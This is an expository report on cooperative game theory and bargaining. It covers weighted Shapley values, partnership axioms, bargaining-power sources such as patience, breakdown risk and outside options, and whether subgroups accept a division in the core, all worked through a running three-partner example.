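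Every such system is a limit of ordinary positive weights. Giving A a weight of 1, B a weight of ε and C a weight of 2ε, then shrinking ε towards zero, leads to the same division. Dehez points out that the limit depends on how fast each weight shrinks. If C's weight were ε² instead, B would end up with all of the 15. Partners who use ranked classes have to state this choice openly, whereas it would be hidden in a list of tiny weights.

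If each class has only one partner, each partner gets its marginal contribution in a single order of joining, lowest class first. Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2022) describe this case in *A characterization of the family of Weighted priority values*. They also allow priorities that don't form a ranking. For instance, A could have priority over C, with no priority either way between B and the other two.

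### Partners who are useless apart

Kalai and Samet keep three of Shapley's axioms: efficiency, additivity and the rule that a null player gets nothing. They replace symmetry with two others, positivity and partnership. Positivity requires that nobody's payoff be negative if adding members never lowers a coalition's value. The partnership axiom applies to a "coalition of partners", a group whose members add nothing to any outsiders unless all of them take part. Such a group acts towards outsiders like one individual, so it should collect a payoff as one, and its members should then divide that payoff as they would divide any sum they could earn only together.

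If A splits into two companies that are useless without each other, the companies are partners in this sense. With a weight of 1 each, they receive 74 each, for a total of 148, which is what A received with a weight of 2. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, they would receive 111 and 37, which also total 148. Kalai and Samet prove that replacing a group of partners with a single player who has their combined weight never changes anyone else's payoff.

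The share rule offers no such protection. Neither company earns anything alone, so the rule counts the 60 as part of a surplus that has grown to 210. With weights of 1 each, the two companies together receive 84 instead of the 120 that A received as one firm.

Only the weighted Shapley values, including those with priority classes, satisfy all five axioms. The priority classes are ruled out if everyone who contributes something must get a strictly positive payoff in games where adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. The axioms don't determine the weights, which Kalai and Samet leave to factors such as bargaining ability, past experience or patience.

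### Luce's rule about odds

Under the partnership axiom, how two members divide their joint payoff does not depend on anyone else. Luce proposed a similar principle for choices in 1959. If someone picks one item three times for every two times they pick another, that ratio should stay the same whatever other items are available. Ertemel (2026) proves in *Recovering Weighted Shapley Values from Position Preferences* that the two principles are equivalent for dividing a surplus.

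Ertemel's argument uses an evaluator who compares positions in a joint project that pays 1 only if everybody in a group S takes part. For each position i, the evaluator names the chance q(i, S) of getting the whole 1 alone that would be just as good as holding the position. Alvin Roth used the same device in 1977 to derive the ordinary Shapley value, assuming that each position in a group of r people is worth a 1/r chance. Ertemel lets the chances differ, provided that none is negative and they add up to one.

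Suppose three members' shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If a project needs only the first two, Luce's rule keeps their odds at 3 to 2, so their shares become 3/5 and 2/5. In general, for a smaller group T inside S,

q(i, T) = q(i, S) / q(T, S)

where q(T, S) is the sum of the shares that T's members have in S.

The partnership axiom implies Luce's rule. In a project that needs everyone in S, no part of T is useful without the rest of T, so T is a coalition of partners. Under the axiom, T's members collect q(T, S) and divide it as they would divide a project of their own, so q(i, S) = q(T, S) × q(i, T). Dividing by q(T, S) gives Luce's rule. The result extends to all games because a dividend involving outsiders goes to either all of the partners or none of them, so the partners split every such dividend they receive in the same ratio.

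The rule doesn't apply when q(T, S) is zero. For example, if the shares are 0, 0 and 1, it doesn't restrict how the first two would divide a project without the third, which allows for priority classes.

Constant odds are a strong assumption about bargaining. If C always took A's side, A might get twice B's share when A and B negotiate alone and three times B's share when C joins them. Fixed weights cannot describe this. A model of such a partnership would need weights that depend on the coalition, and it would have to drop the partnership axiom.

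Where the assumption holds, comparisons between pairs are enough to recover the weights. Suppose an evaluator thinks A and B should split a two-person project 2/3 to 1/3, and B and C should split one 1/3 to 2/3. This gives A twice B's weight and B half of C's. Multiplying the ratios gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, so A and C should split equally. If the evaluator instead gives A 60% and C 40%, the ratio is 1.5 and no weights fit all three answers. Ten parties need only 45 such comparisons, which can then be used to predict the division of every larger project.

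A player who gets a share of zero in a pair is in a lower priority class than the other player. In one of Ertemel's examples, players 1 and 2 split 2/3 to 1/3, players 3 and 4 split 3/4 to 1/4, and player 1 or 2 takes everything when paired with player 3 or 4. In a project that needs players 1, 2 and 3, the shares must be 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The priorities also have to be transitive, which excludes the looser arrangements of Béal and colleagues.

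Even if small groups pass the tests, larger ones may not fit. Four players could split equally in every group of two or three and still have shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 when the project needs all four. Ertemel also assumes exact answers, but a real evaluator would struggle to tell a share of zero from a very small one. The weights describe only how one evaluator values the positions, which may differ from what the players would extract from one another.

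### When more weight means less money

One person owns a left glove and two others each own a right glove. A pair is worth 1. One of the right-glove owners has a weight of w, and the other two people each have a weight of 1.

Each right-glove owner can form a pair with the left-glove owner, so two pairs have a dividend of 1. Together the three people can still make only one pair of gloves, so the dividend of the full group is 1 − 2 = −1. The owner with weight w gets w/(w + 1) of the dividend it creates with the left-glove owner, and bears w/(w + 2) of the negative one. Its payoff is

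w/(w + 1) − w/(w + 2) = w / [(w + 1)(w + 2)]

| Weight w | Owner with weight w | Rival right-glove owner | Left-glove owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 (0.167) | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 3/20 (0.150) | 0.300 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 5/66 (0.076) | 0.417 | 0.508 |

A little extra weight raises the owner's payoff, which peaks at about 0.172 when w is 1.41, falls back to 1/6 when w is 2, and keeps falling as w grows. The rival, who holds the other right glove, benefits most. The weighted owner adds something only by joining after the left-glove owner and before the rival. With a large weight, the owner nearly always joins last, after the other two have made a pair.

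Dehez credits Guillermo Owen with first noticing that a player's payoff can fall when their weight rises, and calls this "an embarrassing fact" for anyone who reads the weights as importance or bargaining ability. In *A Note on the Shapley Value* (1968), Owen proposed thinking of the weights as "coefficients of slowness to reach decision". Slowness helps a player whom the others need and must wait for, such as the last landowner on the route of a railway, but hurts a player they can replace.

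Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, tries to restore the interpretation of weights as bargaining power. Strong bargainers take more of a gain, so they should also bear less of a loss. Haeringer therefore splits positive dividends in proportion to the weights and negative ones in proportion to their inverses, so that a party with three times another's weight bears a third as much of a loss. A party's payoff then never falls when its weight rises.

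The repair can leave players with less than they could earn without the others. In the glove market, an owner with a weight of 10 would now get about 0.86, and the other two people would share the remaining 0.14, although they could make a pair and earn the whole 1 without that owner. In Haeringer's example, three players earn nothing alone, one pair can earn 12, the other two pairs can earn 6 each, and the full group can earn 12. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the weakest player gets −1.05, which is worse than earning nothing alone. Haeringer also has to weaken additivity, which now applies only to games whose dividends have matching signs.

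Radzik (2012), in *A new look at the role of players' weights in the weighted Shapley value*, starts from wide families of weighted values and adds axioms, some about the weights themselves, until only the weighted Shapley value is left. This makes it hard to blame the formula alone for the problem, which comes from interpreting the weights as bargaining power in games where parties can replace one another.

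Dov Monderer, Samet and Shapley proved in 1992 that raising a party's weight never lowers its own payoff, whatever the starting weights, if and only if the game is convex, meaning that no party's marginal contribution shrinks as the group it joins grows. The glove market is not convex because a second right glove adds nothing. The game between A, B and C is convex, and C's payoff would rise from 24 to about 43 if its weight went from 2 to 10.

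Even in a convex game, giving a partner a larger weight also gives it more to lose if the other partner leaves, because it was already getting more of the joint gains. Under the ordinary Shapley value, two partners lose equal amounts from each other's departure, but with weights their losses are proportional to those weights. A would lose 76 if B left, while B would lose only 38 if A left. This fits poorly with the idea of weights as power, since the stronger party in most negotiations is the one with less to lose from a breakdown.

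### Weights from the size of a group

Size is a more concrete source of weights, since players are often groups, such as unions, cities or parties in a coalition government. Kalai and Samet ask when a group's headcount is the right weight. Kalai had explained unequal weights in Nash's solution using five equal bargainers, two for A, one for B and two for C. If A and C can each act only when both of their members agree, the ordinary Shapley value of the five-person game gives 148 to A, 68 to B and 24 to C. The weighted value gives the same division with weights of 2, 1 and 2, and the five people correspond to the five slips in the urn.

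The result reverses if any one member can act for the whole group. A now joins as soon as its first member arrives, which tends to be early, when A adds less. The groups receive 111, 110 and 19, so both two-person groups do worse than under equal weights. Having many members helps a group only if outsiders need every one of them, because the members undercut each other when any one is enough.

Kalai and Samet recommend this second kind of weighting for sharing costs. A cost often arises as soon as any member of a group uses a facility, and the heaviest user should bear the largest part of it. With three or more players, equal weights are the only positive weights for which the two methods agree on every game, and both then give the ordinary Shapley value.

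John Harsanyi pointed out that, oddly, people can lose by forming a bloc if its size is ignored. Three people who are all needed to earn a dollar get a third each. If two of them form a bloc that counts as one party, the bloc gets half, which leaves its members a quarter each. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure*, discuss several ways of dividing money first between blocs and then within them, and suggest headcount as a natural weight. Weighting by headcount would give the bloc two thirds of the dollar, so its members would lose nothing by joining forces.

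The same thing can happen to A and B. Under the ordinary Shapley value, they receive 218 between them if they bargain separately. If they bargain with C as a single party, they receive 186 plus half of the 54 that C adds, or 213. If they have a combined weight of 2 and C has a weight of 1, they receive two thirds of the 54, for a total of 222.

Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, shows how bargaining can lead to weighting blocs by headcount. If people keep an equal chance to make proposals after joining a bloc, the blocs' payoffs match the weighted Shapley value with their sizes as weights. Under this rule, forming a bloc never hurts its members in convex games.

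Weighting by headcount can also give absurd results. If one owner and a thousand workers need each other to run a factory, the workers together get about 99.9% of the gain, even if the factory would run just as well with 999 of them.

### Sharing motorway tolls

Some weights come from a measurement that nobody needs to dispute. In *Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks*, Shan and Chu (2026) study drivers who pay a single toll for a trip over road segments run by different operators. A route earns its toll only if all its segments are open, so each toll is a dividend of the segments on that route. Shan and Chu divide the distance-based part of the toll in proportion to the segments' lengths, adjusted for any special tariff. Fixed surcharges go to the segments that levy them, in proportion to the amounts they charge.

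In a small example, trips over segments 1 and 2 bring in 60, and trips over segments 2 and 3 bring in 30. The ordinary Shapley value gives the segments 30, 45 and 15. If segment 2 has twice the weight of the others, the payoffs become 20, 60 and 10. Dividing the total of 90 in proportion to the same weights would give 22.5, 45 and 22.5, so segments 1 and 3 would earn the same even though the trips over segment 1 bring in twice as much as those over segment 3. Because all the dividends are positive, giving a segment a larger weight can't reduce its operator's payoff.

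Shan and Chu's larger example has two routes between the same two points. Trips on one route bring in 760, made up of a 600 distance charge and a 160 surcharge on the route's second segment. The second segment's adjusted length is twice the first's, so it receives 400 of the distance charge and the whole surcharge, 560 in total, while the first segment receives 200. Equal sharing would give each segment 380.

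If 20 cars and 10 trucks then switch to the other route, every vehicle still travels between the same two points and pays the same toll, so the network's total revenue stays at 1,590. But the second segment's revenue falls from 560 to 340. The switch wouldn't show up in records of where vehicles enter and leave the network, so operators who share tolls this way also have to track which route each vehicle takes.

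## Where does bargaining power come from, and can it be measured?

Bargaining power has no measure as simple as the length of a road segment, which motorway operators can use to set their weights. This report has so far assumed the weights of 2, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. With freely chosen weights, the asymmetric Nash solution can produce any efficient division, so *Bargaining via Weber's law* calls it "meaningless without a concrete weight-attributing mechanism".

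Game theorists look for such mechanisms by modelling the negotiation: who can make an offer, how long a reply takes, and what happens after a refusal. In several of these models, the parties divide the surplus by the share rule, with weights that depend on facts an outsider could check, at least in principle.

### Patience

Suppose two parties have 100 units to divide. The lecture notes *ECO2030* (Osborne, 2018) start with a single offer, made by the first party, which the second can only accept or refuse. The first party asks for all 100 and gets it, because the second would get nothing by refusing. If the second party can make one counteroffer, and delay doesn't reduce the value of the units, it turns down anything less than 100 and then claims everything, so whoever makes the last offer has all the power. That power is smaller when delay does reduce their value. If the second party values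 100 units in the next round as much as 90 now, the first party offers 90 and keeps 10.

Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 has no last round. The parties take turns making offers for as long as they like, and each prefers money now to money later. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be what a unit received one round later is worth to each of them today. A proposer offers the other party exactly what that party could get by refusing and making the next offer itself. If x is the share that the first party keeps when it proposes, and y is the share that the second keeps when it proposes, then

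x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x

and so x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂). Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither party believes threats that the other would not want to carry out. The parties agree on the first offer. Delay never happens, but what it would cost determines the division.

Suppose the first party discounts the future at 5% a year and the second at 10%. With one offer a year, the first party gets 68.3% if it makes the opening offer and 65.0% if it doesn't. With monthly offers, the figures are 66.8% and 66.5%. As the delay between offers approaches zero, the advantage of going first disappears, and each party's share becomes the other's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. The first party, which is more patient, then gets 10/15, or two thirds. This is the share rule with each party weighted by one over its discount rate, which gives weights of 20 and 10.

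The formula holds only if delay costs each party a percentage of what it will receive. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) also describes the case in which each round costs a fixed sum. If the party making the first offer loses 1 unit per round and the other loses 2, the first party gets all 100. If the costs are reversed, the first party gets only 1. A party whose costs are half the other's therefore gets two thirds of the surplus when costs are percentages, but practically all of it when they are fixed sums.

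Even with percentage costs, the weights depend partly on how the parties' preferences are described. Someone who values money linearly and discounts it at 5% makes the same choices between sooner and later payments as someone whose utility is the square of the money and who discounts that utility at 10%. If the patient party is described in the second way, both parties discount at 10%, and Nash's symmetric solution maximises x² × (1 − x), which again gives x = 2/3. The parties then have equal bargaining power, and the patient party's larger share comes from its utility function.

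Rubinstein's result does not extend to three parties. In an example by Avner Shaked, three people take turns proposing a division, and both others have to accept it. If a unit in the next round is worth at least half a unit today, any division can be an equilibrium. A proposer who asks for more than their expected share must leave someone else with less than half. That person refuses, because everyone now expects them to receive the whole amount in the next round. The rules of the game do not rule out such expectations.

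Theorists usually restore a single answer by assuming that the parties' plans do not depend on past offers. When offers are frequent, the shares are then again proportional to one over each party's discount rate. If A and C discount at 5% and B at 10%, A, B and C have weights of 2, 1 and 2. The assumption is strong because, as Binmore and colleagues point out, someone who has always demanded 60% is still expected to ask for 50% next time if that was the original plan.

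### Breakdown, offers and votes

Parties may also settle because they fear the talks will collapse. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compare this motive with impatience. In their second model, each refusal carries a small risk that an outside event will end the negotiation for good. Both parties face the same risk, so their agreement approaches Nash's symmetric solution as that risk shrinks toward zero.

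When both motives are present, party i's weight is

w(i) = 1 / (λ + r(i))

where λ is the rate at which talks break down and r(i) is the party's discount rate. Take the parties with discount rates of 5% and 10%, and suppose that neither gets anything after a breakdown. The patient party's share is two thirds if breakdown is impossible, 60% if λ is 5% a year, and only 51% if λ is 100% a year, which means that talks would last a year on average before collapsing. Patience is worth little to a party that is unlikely to have time to use it.

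In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), the bargainers cause the breakdowns themselves. Each chooses a level of toughness and, if the talks succeed, receives its own toughness divided by the total. This is the share rule with scores that the parties choose themselves. In the basic example, the chance of breakdown is the total toughness divided by 12. Each party then chooses a toughness of 3, half of all negotiations fail, and the rest end in an equal split. A party with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it would lose more from a breakdown. Unequal shares therefore require some other difference between the parties, such as one being more averse to risk.

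Control over the offers is another source of power. Suppose a draw before each round decides who proposes, the first party wins it with probability p, and both discount equally. Let V be the first party's expected share. It keeps 1 − δ(1 − V) when it proposes and gets δV when it doesn't, so

V = p × [1 − δ(1 − V)] + (1 − p) × δV

which simplifies to V = p. A party that makes 40% of the offers can expect 40% of the surplus, however patient the two are. If their patience differs too, and offers are frequent, the weight becomes the chance of proposing divided by the discount rate. A party that discounts at 10% is then as strong as one that discounts at 5%, provided it proposes twice as often. (Kalai's copies of players and blocs weighted by headcount can work in a similar way, since extra people may bring extra vetoes or extra turns to speak.)

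A party that could bind itself to refuse anything below 80 out of 100 would get 80, since the other party's best option would be to take 20. Binmore and colleagues doubt, as the economist Thomas Schelling did, that people can often do this. A "final offer" is only bluster if the party making it would rather keep talking after the other side refuses. In a model that Vincent Crawford published in 1982, parties face a penalty for backing down from a demand, but they don't know how large it will be when they make the demand. They sometimes end in deadlock, and a larger penalty does not necessarily make deadlock rarer.

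A committee's voting rule can give some members more power than others. The usual measure is the Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value of a game where a coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 if it doesn't. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Noncooperative foundations of bargaining power in committees and the Shapley-Shubik index*, model committees that seek consensus under a voting rule, and vary how members take turns. The index and similar ones are limiting cases of the bargaining power that the rule gives each member.

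A partner's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. Suppose the partnership agreement gives A two votes, B one and C two. A and C each have twice as many votes as B, but neither has twice B's power whether a decision needs three, four or five votes. If it needs three, any two partners can win, so the index is 1/3 for each. If it needs four, A and C must agree and B's vote never matters, so the index is 1/2 for A and C and 0 for B. If it needs all five, every partner has a veto and the index is again 1/3 for each.

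With the four-vote rule, weights of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 would give payoffs of 135, 30 and 75. B would get none of the surplus, although the total would fall from 240 to 84 without B. *Cooperative bargaining foundations of the Shapley-Shubik index* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2009) states that this use of the index requires every winning coalition to be able to impose any agreement it likes. That may be true of a board voting on a budget, but it is doubtful for three partners, because A and C cannot vote to make B keep working. If anyone can leave, an agreement effectively needs everyone's consent, so the voting rule gives no partner more power than another.

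### Disagreement payoffs and outside options

A good alternative to the deal also makes a party stronger, but how much stronger depends on when the party can use it. Suppose two equally powerful parties are dividing 100 units, and only one of them has an alternative.

| Value of the alternative | Split if it is a disagreement payoff | Split if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 65 to 35 | 50 to 50 |
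| 60 | 80 to 20 | 60 to 40 |

The parties measure their gains from their disagreement payoffs. If the total is 100 and one party's disagreement payoff is 30 while the other's is zero, they split the remaining 70 equally and the first party gets 65. An outside option affects the split only if its holder would actually leave to take it. A party that gets 50 from an equal split wouldn't leave for an option worth 30, so threatening to leave doesn't change the split. It would leave for an option worth 60, so the other party raises its offer to 60 but has no reason to go higher.

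Raising the value of the alternative by one unit therefore adds half a unit to the holder's payoff if the alternative is a disagreement payoff. If it is an outside option, each extra unit adds nothing until the option is worth 50, and a full unit after that.

Which treatment is right depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree:

- If the cost of delay pushes them to settle, the disagreement payoffs are what they receive while the talks drag on. For a wage dispute, this means the incomes of the workers and the firm during the strike.
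- If they settle for fear of a breakdown, the disagreement payoffs are what they would receive after an outside event had ended the talks.
- If a party can get something only by choosing to walk away, it is an outside option and sets a minimum for that party's payoff.

In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton complain that economists often "naively" substitute outside options for disagreement payoffs. Their laboratory results supported distinguishing between the two. In wage bargaining, the mistake would be to use what workers could earn in another job instead of their income during a strike. A worker with savings and no other job offer may be in a stronger position than one with a mediocre offer and no savings.

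The outside-option result also depends on who can leave, and when. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, calls this a bazaar and contrasts it with a "high-tech market", where a party can also leave after the other has refused its offer. A proposer there can credibly threaten to leave if refused, which makes the responder's threat to delay ineffective and gives the first proposer much more power. Shaked studied this second case in 1987 and found several equilibria, in only some of which people believe the threat to leave.

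A bargainer's alternative to agreement may be a deal with someone else who will also bargain. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Suppose the first buyer values the item at 100 and the second at 60. If the buyers can bid against each other, the first has to match the most the second would pay, so the price is 60. If the seller must phone them one at a time, hanging up on the first buyer only starts a negotiation with the second over 60, from which the seller can expect about 30. Because that is less than the seller can get from the first buyer, the first buyer can ignore the threat, and the price stays near 50. The Shapley value assigns 60 to the seller, 30 to the first buyer and 10 to the second, although the second buyer gets nothing in either negotiation.

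The share rule gives each partner its stand-alone value before dividing the rest. This is correct if A can go on earning 60 and B 30 while the partners negotiate. If A and B would have to abandon the talks to earn them, those amounts are outside options. The partners would then divide the whole 240 by weight and receive 96, 48 and 96. A and B both get more than they could earn alone, so neither would leave, and their stand-alone values do not affect the result. C receives 36 more than under the share rule.

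If A could instead earn 100 alone, the others would have to raise its payoff from 96 to 100. B and C would divide the remaining 140 in proportion to their weights and get 46.7 and 93.3.

### Turning the sources into a score

Few partnerships keep records of discount rates or breakdown risks, so analysts often score power from whatever evidence they have. Pant and Yu give a formula for one of their inputs, how far one party depends on another. The analyst lists party i's goals, weights them by importance, and rates how critical party j is to each. The rating is 1 if j is the only provider of what i needs, 1/n if there are n equally good providers, and 0 if i doesn't need j for that goal. The dependence of i on j is then

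sum of (importance × criticality) / sum of importance

Suppose an app developer has three goals, with importance 50, 30 and 20. The platform is essential to the first, one of three possible providers for the second, and irrelevant to the third. The developer's dependence on the platform is (50 + 30/3)/100, or 0.6. If the platform relies on apps for goals worth 40 of its 100 points, and this developer is one of twenty who could supply them, the platform's dependence on the developer is (40/20)/100, or 0.02.

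These figures describe a real imbalance, but they don't determine a bargaining weight. Using them directly would make the platform thirty times as powerful as the developer, and three hundred times if there were two hundred developers. Pant and Yu give no formula for converting dependence into the score, and they warn that market position, dependence and uniqueness may point in different directions. These inputs can also overlap, since a platform without rivals would rate highly on all three, and all three ratings might reflect the same fact.

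Other analysts measure bargaining power by a single figure that everyone can verify. *Co-Investment with Payoff-Sharing Mechanism for Cooperative Decision-Making in Network Design Games* (2025), by He, Censi and colleagues, models public transport operators that can pool part of their budgets to build lines in each other's areas. Each operator's weight in an asymmetric Nash solution is its share of the pooled money. In the case study, Zurich's budget is ten times Winterthur's, so if both commit the same fraction, Winterthur's weight is 1/11, or about 9%.

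The payoff to Winterthur, the smaller city, depends heavily on the choice of weights. With equal weights, its payoff is at least 99% higher than without cooperation once the two cities pool more than 37% of their budgets, and at least 206% higher above 70%. With weights based on investment, He and colleagues report guaranteed improvements of only 6% and 26%. They justify the investment weights by arguing that whoever pays more generally has more influence, but they grant that influence can also come from politics or a central place in the network. When they test weights based on network size in a different case study, the smaller region's gains still decline once it commits a large enough part of its budget. This supports their conclusion about over-committing, but it isn't evidence that either investment or network size measures bargaining power.

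Investment is easier to defend as a measure of what an operator has put at stake than as a measure of its bargaining power. Money already spent may even weaken an operator's position, since the operator can no longer threaten to withhold it.

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, measure power by influence instead. They compare how much the outcome would change if a party wanted something else with how much it would change if that party could dictate the result. In one example, a player receives a whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise, a second player proposes a division and keeps everything. The first player's expected share is 90%, but its power is zero because the outcome would be the same whatever that player wanted.

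For firms in a cartel that cannot pay each other, the measure reduces, under mild assumptions, to each firm's profit divided by what it would earn as a monopolist. In the example by Qin and colleagues, the two firms that agreed on output without side payments earned 42.4 and 11.9. As monopolists they would earn 100 and 25, which gives ratios of 0.42 and 0.48, so the firm with the smaller profit has slightly more influence over the agreement.

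This approach separates power from luck, which a measure based on shares cannot do. But it requires a complete model of the negotiation, including what would happen if the parties' preferences were different. An analyst with such a model can already predict the division and doesn't need weights for the share rule.

### Counting an advantage twice

Any scoring method can go wrong by including an advantage that the baseline already covers. With equal weights, the party whose disagreement payoff is 30 out of 100 gets 65. If an analyst raises that party's score from 1 to 1.5 because it has a good alternative, it gets 60% of the remaining 70, or 42, for a total of 72. The extra 7 units come from counting the same alternative twice.

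*Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024) builds this into a formula. In one of its cases, each party's bargaining strength equals its disagreement payoff, which the paper calls "a reasonable assumption". If d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs as fractions of the total, the first party's weight is (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2. With payoffs of 0.3 and 0, the weight is 0.65, which is already the party's whole share under Nash's symmetric solution. The formula then multiplies the surplus of 0.7 by that weight and adds the 0.3 again, for a final share of 0.755. When the total is 100, an alternative worth 30 can therefore lead to a payoff of 50, 65 or 75.5, depending on whether the analyst treats it as an outside option, a disagreement payoff, or a disagreement payoff that also sets the weight.

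Proportional division goes furthest in this direction, because it uses stand-alone values as both the baseline and the weights. Partners may choose it because they consider it fair, but they can't justify it on the grounds that the weights measure an additional source of power.

Pant and Yu list outside options among the inputs to their score, although each firm's baseline share is already the value of what it produces by itself. If a firm's best alternative is to keep producing alone, the score should leave it out because the baseline already counts it. If the alternative is a deal with another partner, the baseline doesn't include it, but it may be a deal the firm would never take. In the Swiss study, a larger budget raises an operator's weight and can also raise its disagreement payoff, as He and colleagues note. Letting the budget affect both is defensible if the weight is meant as a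 return on capital, but harder to defend if the weight represents leverage.

The same doubt applies to A and B, because A has twice B's weight and twice B's stand-alone value. A can keep the higher weight if it reflects patience. If it was assigned because A earns more alone, A and B should have equal weights. The weights would then be 1, 1 and 2, and the payoffs 97.5, 67.5 and 75, which leaves A 22.5 worse off than before.

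An advantage belongs in a party's baseline if it raises what the party receives without a deal, and in its bargaining weight if it makes it easier to hold out for a better deal. For example, a business that A can run during the talks belongs in A's baseline, while savings that let C wait another year belong in C's weight because they don't change what C could earn without its partners.

### What one division can reveal

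Suppose an observer sees two parties divide 100 units into 65 and 35 and knows that the second party would get nothing without a deal. If the first party's disagreement payoff is d and its weight is w, as a fraction of the total, then

65 = d + w × (100 − d)

This is one equation with two unknowns, the disagreement payoff and the bargaining weight. A disagreement payoff of 0 implies a weight of 0.65, and one of 30 implies equal power. If the disagreement payoff is 50, the weight is only 0.3, so the party with the larger payment is the weaker bargainer. Economists call this an identification problem: more precise data on the same division would not separate the two unknowns.

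Differences in patience can be just as hard to tell apart from differences in what the parties would receive after a breakdown. Suppose the first party discounts at 5% and the second at 10%, and a breakdown would leave the first with 30 and the second with 0. In the model that combines delay with breakdown, the first party's disagreement payoff is 30 × λ/(λ + 0.05), because it receives the 30 only when the talks break down.

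| Breakdown rate per year | First party's disagreement payoff | First party's share of the surplus | First party's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 66.7 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 60.0% | 66.0 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 54.5% | 65.5 |
| 100% | 28.6 | 51.2% | 65.1 |

The total barely changes from row to row. In the first row the advantage comes entirely from patience, and in the last row almost entirely from the 30 the party would get after a breakdown.

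Researchers can separate the first party's bargaining weight, w, from its disagreement payoff by observing how its share changes when either the amount to divide or the disagreement payoff changes. If the amount to divide rises by 10 and the disagreement payoff stays the same, the first party's payoff rises by 10w. If its disagreement payoff rises by 10 and the amount stays the same, its payoff rises by 10 × (1 − w). In the second case, a rise of 5 would indicate equal power, and a rise of 3.5 would indicate a weight of 0.65. This method works only if the change does not affect the weight.

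Economists who study negotiated prices, such as those between hospitals and insurers, usually estimate from demand and cost data what each side would earn with and without a deal, then find the bargaining weight that best reproduces the observed prices. In wage studies, they compare how pay responds to a firm's profits and to what workers could earn elsewhere. Either way, a wrong assumption about disagreement payoffs distorts the estimated weight. Suppose a worker has an outside option that is too poor to use, even after it improves by 10. The improvement doesn't change the wage. An economist who mistakes the option for a disagreement payoff would expect the wage to rise by 10 × (1 − w), where w is the worker's weight, and so would wrongly conclude that w = 1 and the worker has all the power.

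*Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026) shows how much can depend on this assumption. It compares an entrepreneur's negotiations with one investor to negotiations with two. In its Nash-in-Nash model, each pair reaches a Nash solution while taking any other deal as given. The researchers first assume equal power, then look for the weights that bring the model's predictions closest to the actual outcomes.

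| Setting and assumption | Investor's weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One investor, equal power | 0.500 | 0.055 |
| One investor, best-fitting weight | 0.355 | 0.040 |
| Two investors, equal power | 0.500 | 0.102 |
| Two investors, best-fitting weight, other deal survives a disagreement | 1.000 | 0.066 |
| Two investors, best-fitting weight, one disagreement ends both deals | 0.462 | 0.045 |

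With one investor, the entrepreneur's estimated share of the bargaining power is almost two thirds. This estimate fits better than a weight fixed at 0.5, but that is modest evidence for it, since a weight that is free to vary can never fit worse than a fixed one.

With two investors, the estimated weight depends on what the entrepreneur is assumed to keep if talks with one of them fail. If the deal with the other investor survives, the best-fitting weight is 1, meaning that investors take the whole gain from every deal. If one failure ends both deals, the investors' average weight is 0.462, close to equality, and the predictions are more accurate. The weight of 1 therefore probably means that the first assumption is wrong, rather than that investors have all the power. The 0.355 from the one-investor negotiations does not match the two-investor estimate under either assumption, so it would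 be risky to treat it as the bargaining power of investors in general.

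## Will subgroups accept the division?

Even if the partners accept the weights of 2, 1 and 2, A and B have a reason to reject the resulting division. The share rule pays A 120 and B 60, or 180 together, but they could earn 186 without C. C receives 60 but raises the total by only 54, so the other 6 comes out of what A and B could have earned as a pair.

Game theorists look for objections of this kind with the core. A division is in the core if it pays out exactly the value of the full group and, for every coalition S,

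sum of the payoffs of S's members ≥ v(S)

No coalition can then earn more by leaving. For a coalition of one, this condition means that no partner gets less than its stand-alone value, which the share rule guarantees whenever the surplus is positive. The share rule can violate the condition for larger coalitions because it ignores what they can earn.

The three payoffs add up to 240, so A and B receive at least 186 exactly when C receives at most 54. C's share of the surplus can therefore be no more than

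54 / 150 = 36%

and the power weights give it 40%. If A and B keep their weights of 2 and 1, C's weight can't exceed the break-even level of about 1.69. The corresponding limits on the other two are loose: B could take up to 84% of the surplus, and A could take all of it.

| Rule | A and B (could earn 186) | A and C (could earn 84) | B and C (could earn 30) | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rule with the power weights | 180 | 180 | 120 | No |
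| Equal surplus division | 190 | 160 | 130 | Yes |
| Shapley value | 218 | 152 | 110 | Yes |
| Weighted Shapley value | 216 | 172 | 92 | Yes |

Dividing the whole 240 equally or by weight also fails, since A and B together would get only 160 or 144, respectively. Proportional division only just passes, because C gets nothing, which is all C could earn alone.

The core rules out some divisions but does not single out one of the rest. Here A can receive from 60 to 210, B from 30 to 156 and C from 0 to 54. In other games the core is empty. If every pair could earn 186, the payoffs of the three pairs would have to add up to at least 558. Each partner belongs to two pairs, so the three partners' payoffs would have to total at least 279. The partnership earns only 240, so under any division some pair could do better by leaving.

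### Convex games

The core of the example is not empty because the game is convex, meaning that no partner's marginal contribution shrinks as the group it joins grows. Suppose the partners join in the order C, A, B, and each receives what it adds. A adds 84 to C, more than the 60 it earns alone. B adds 156 to A and C, more than the 126 it would add to A. Together A and B therefore receive 240, more than the 60 + 126 = 186 they could earn as a pair. The same comparison works for any coalition and any order, so in a convex game every order of joining gives a division in the core.

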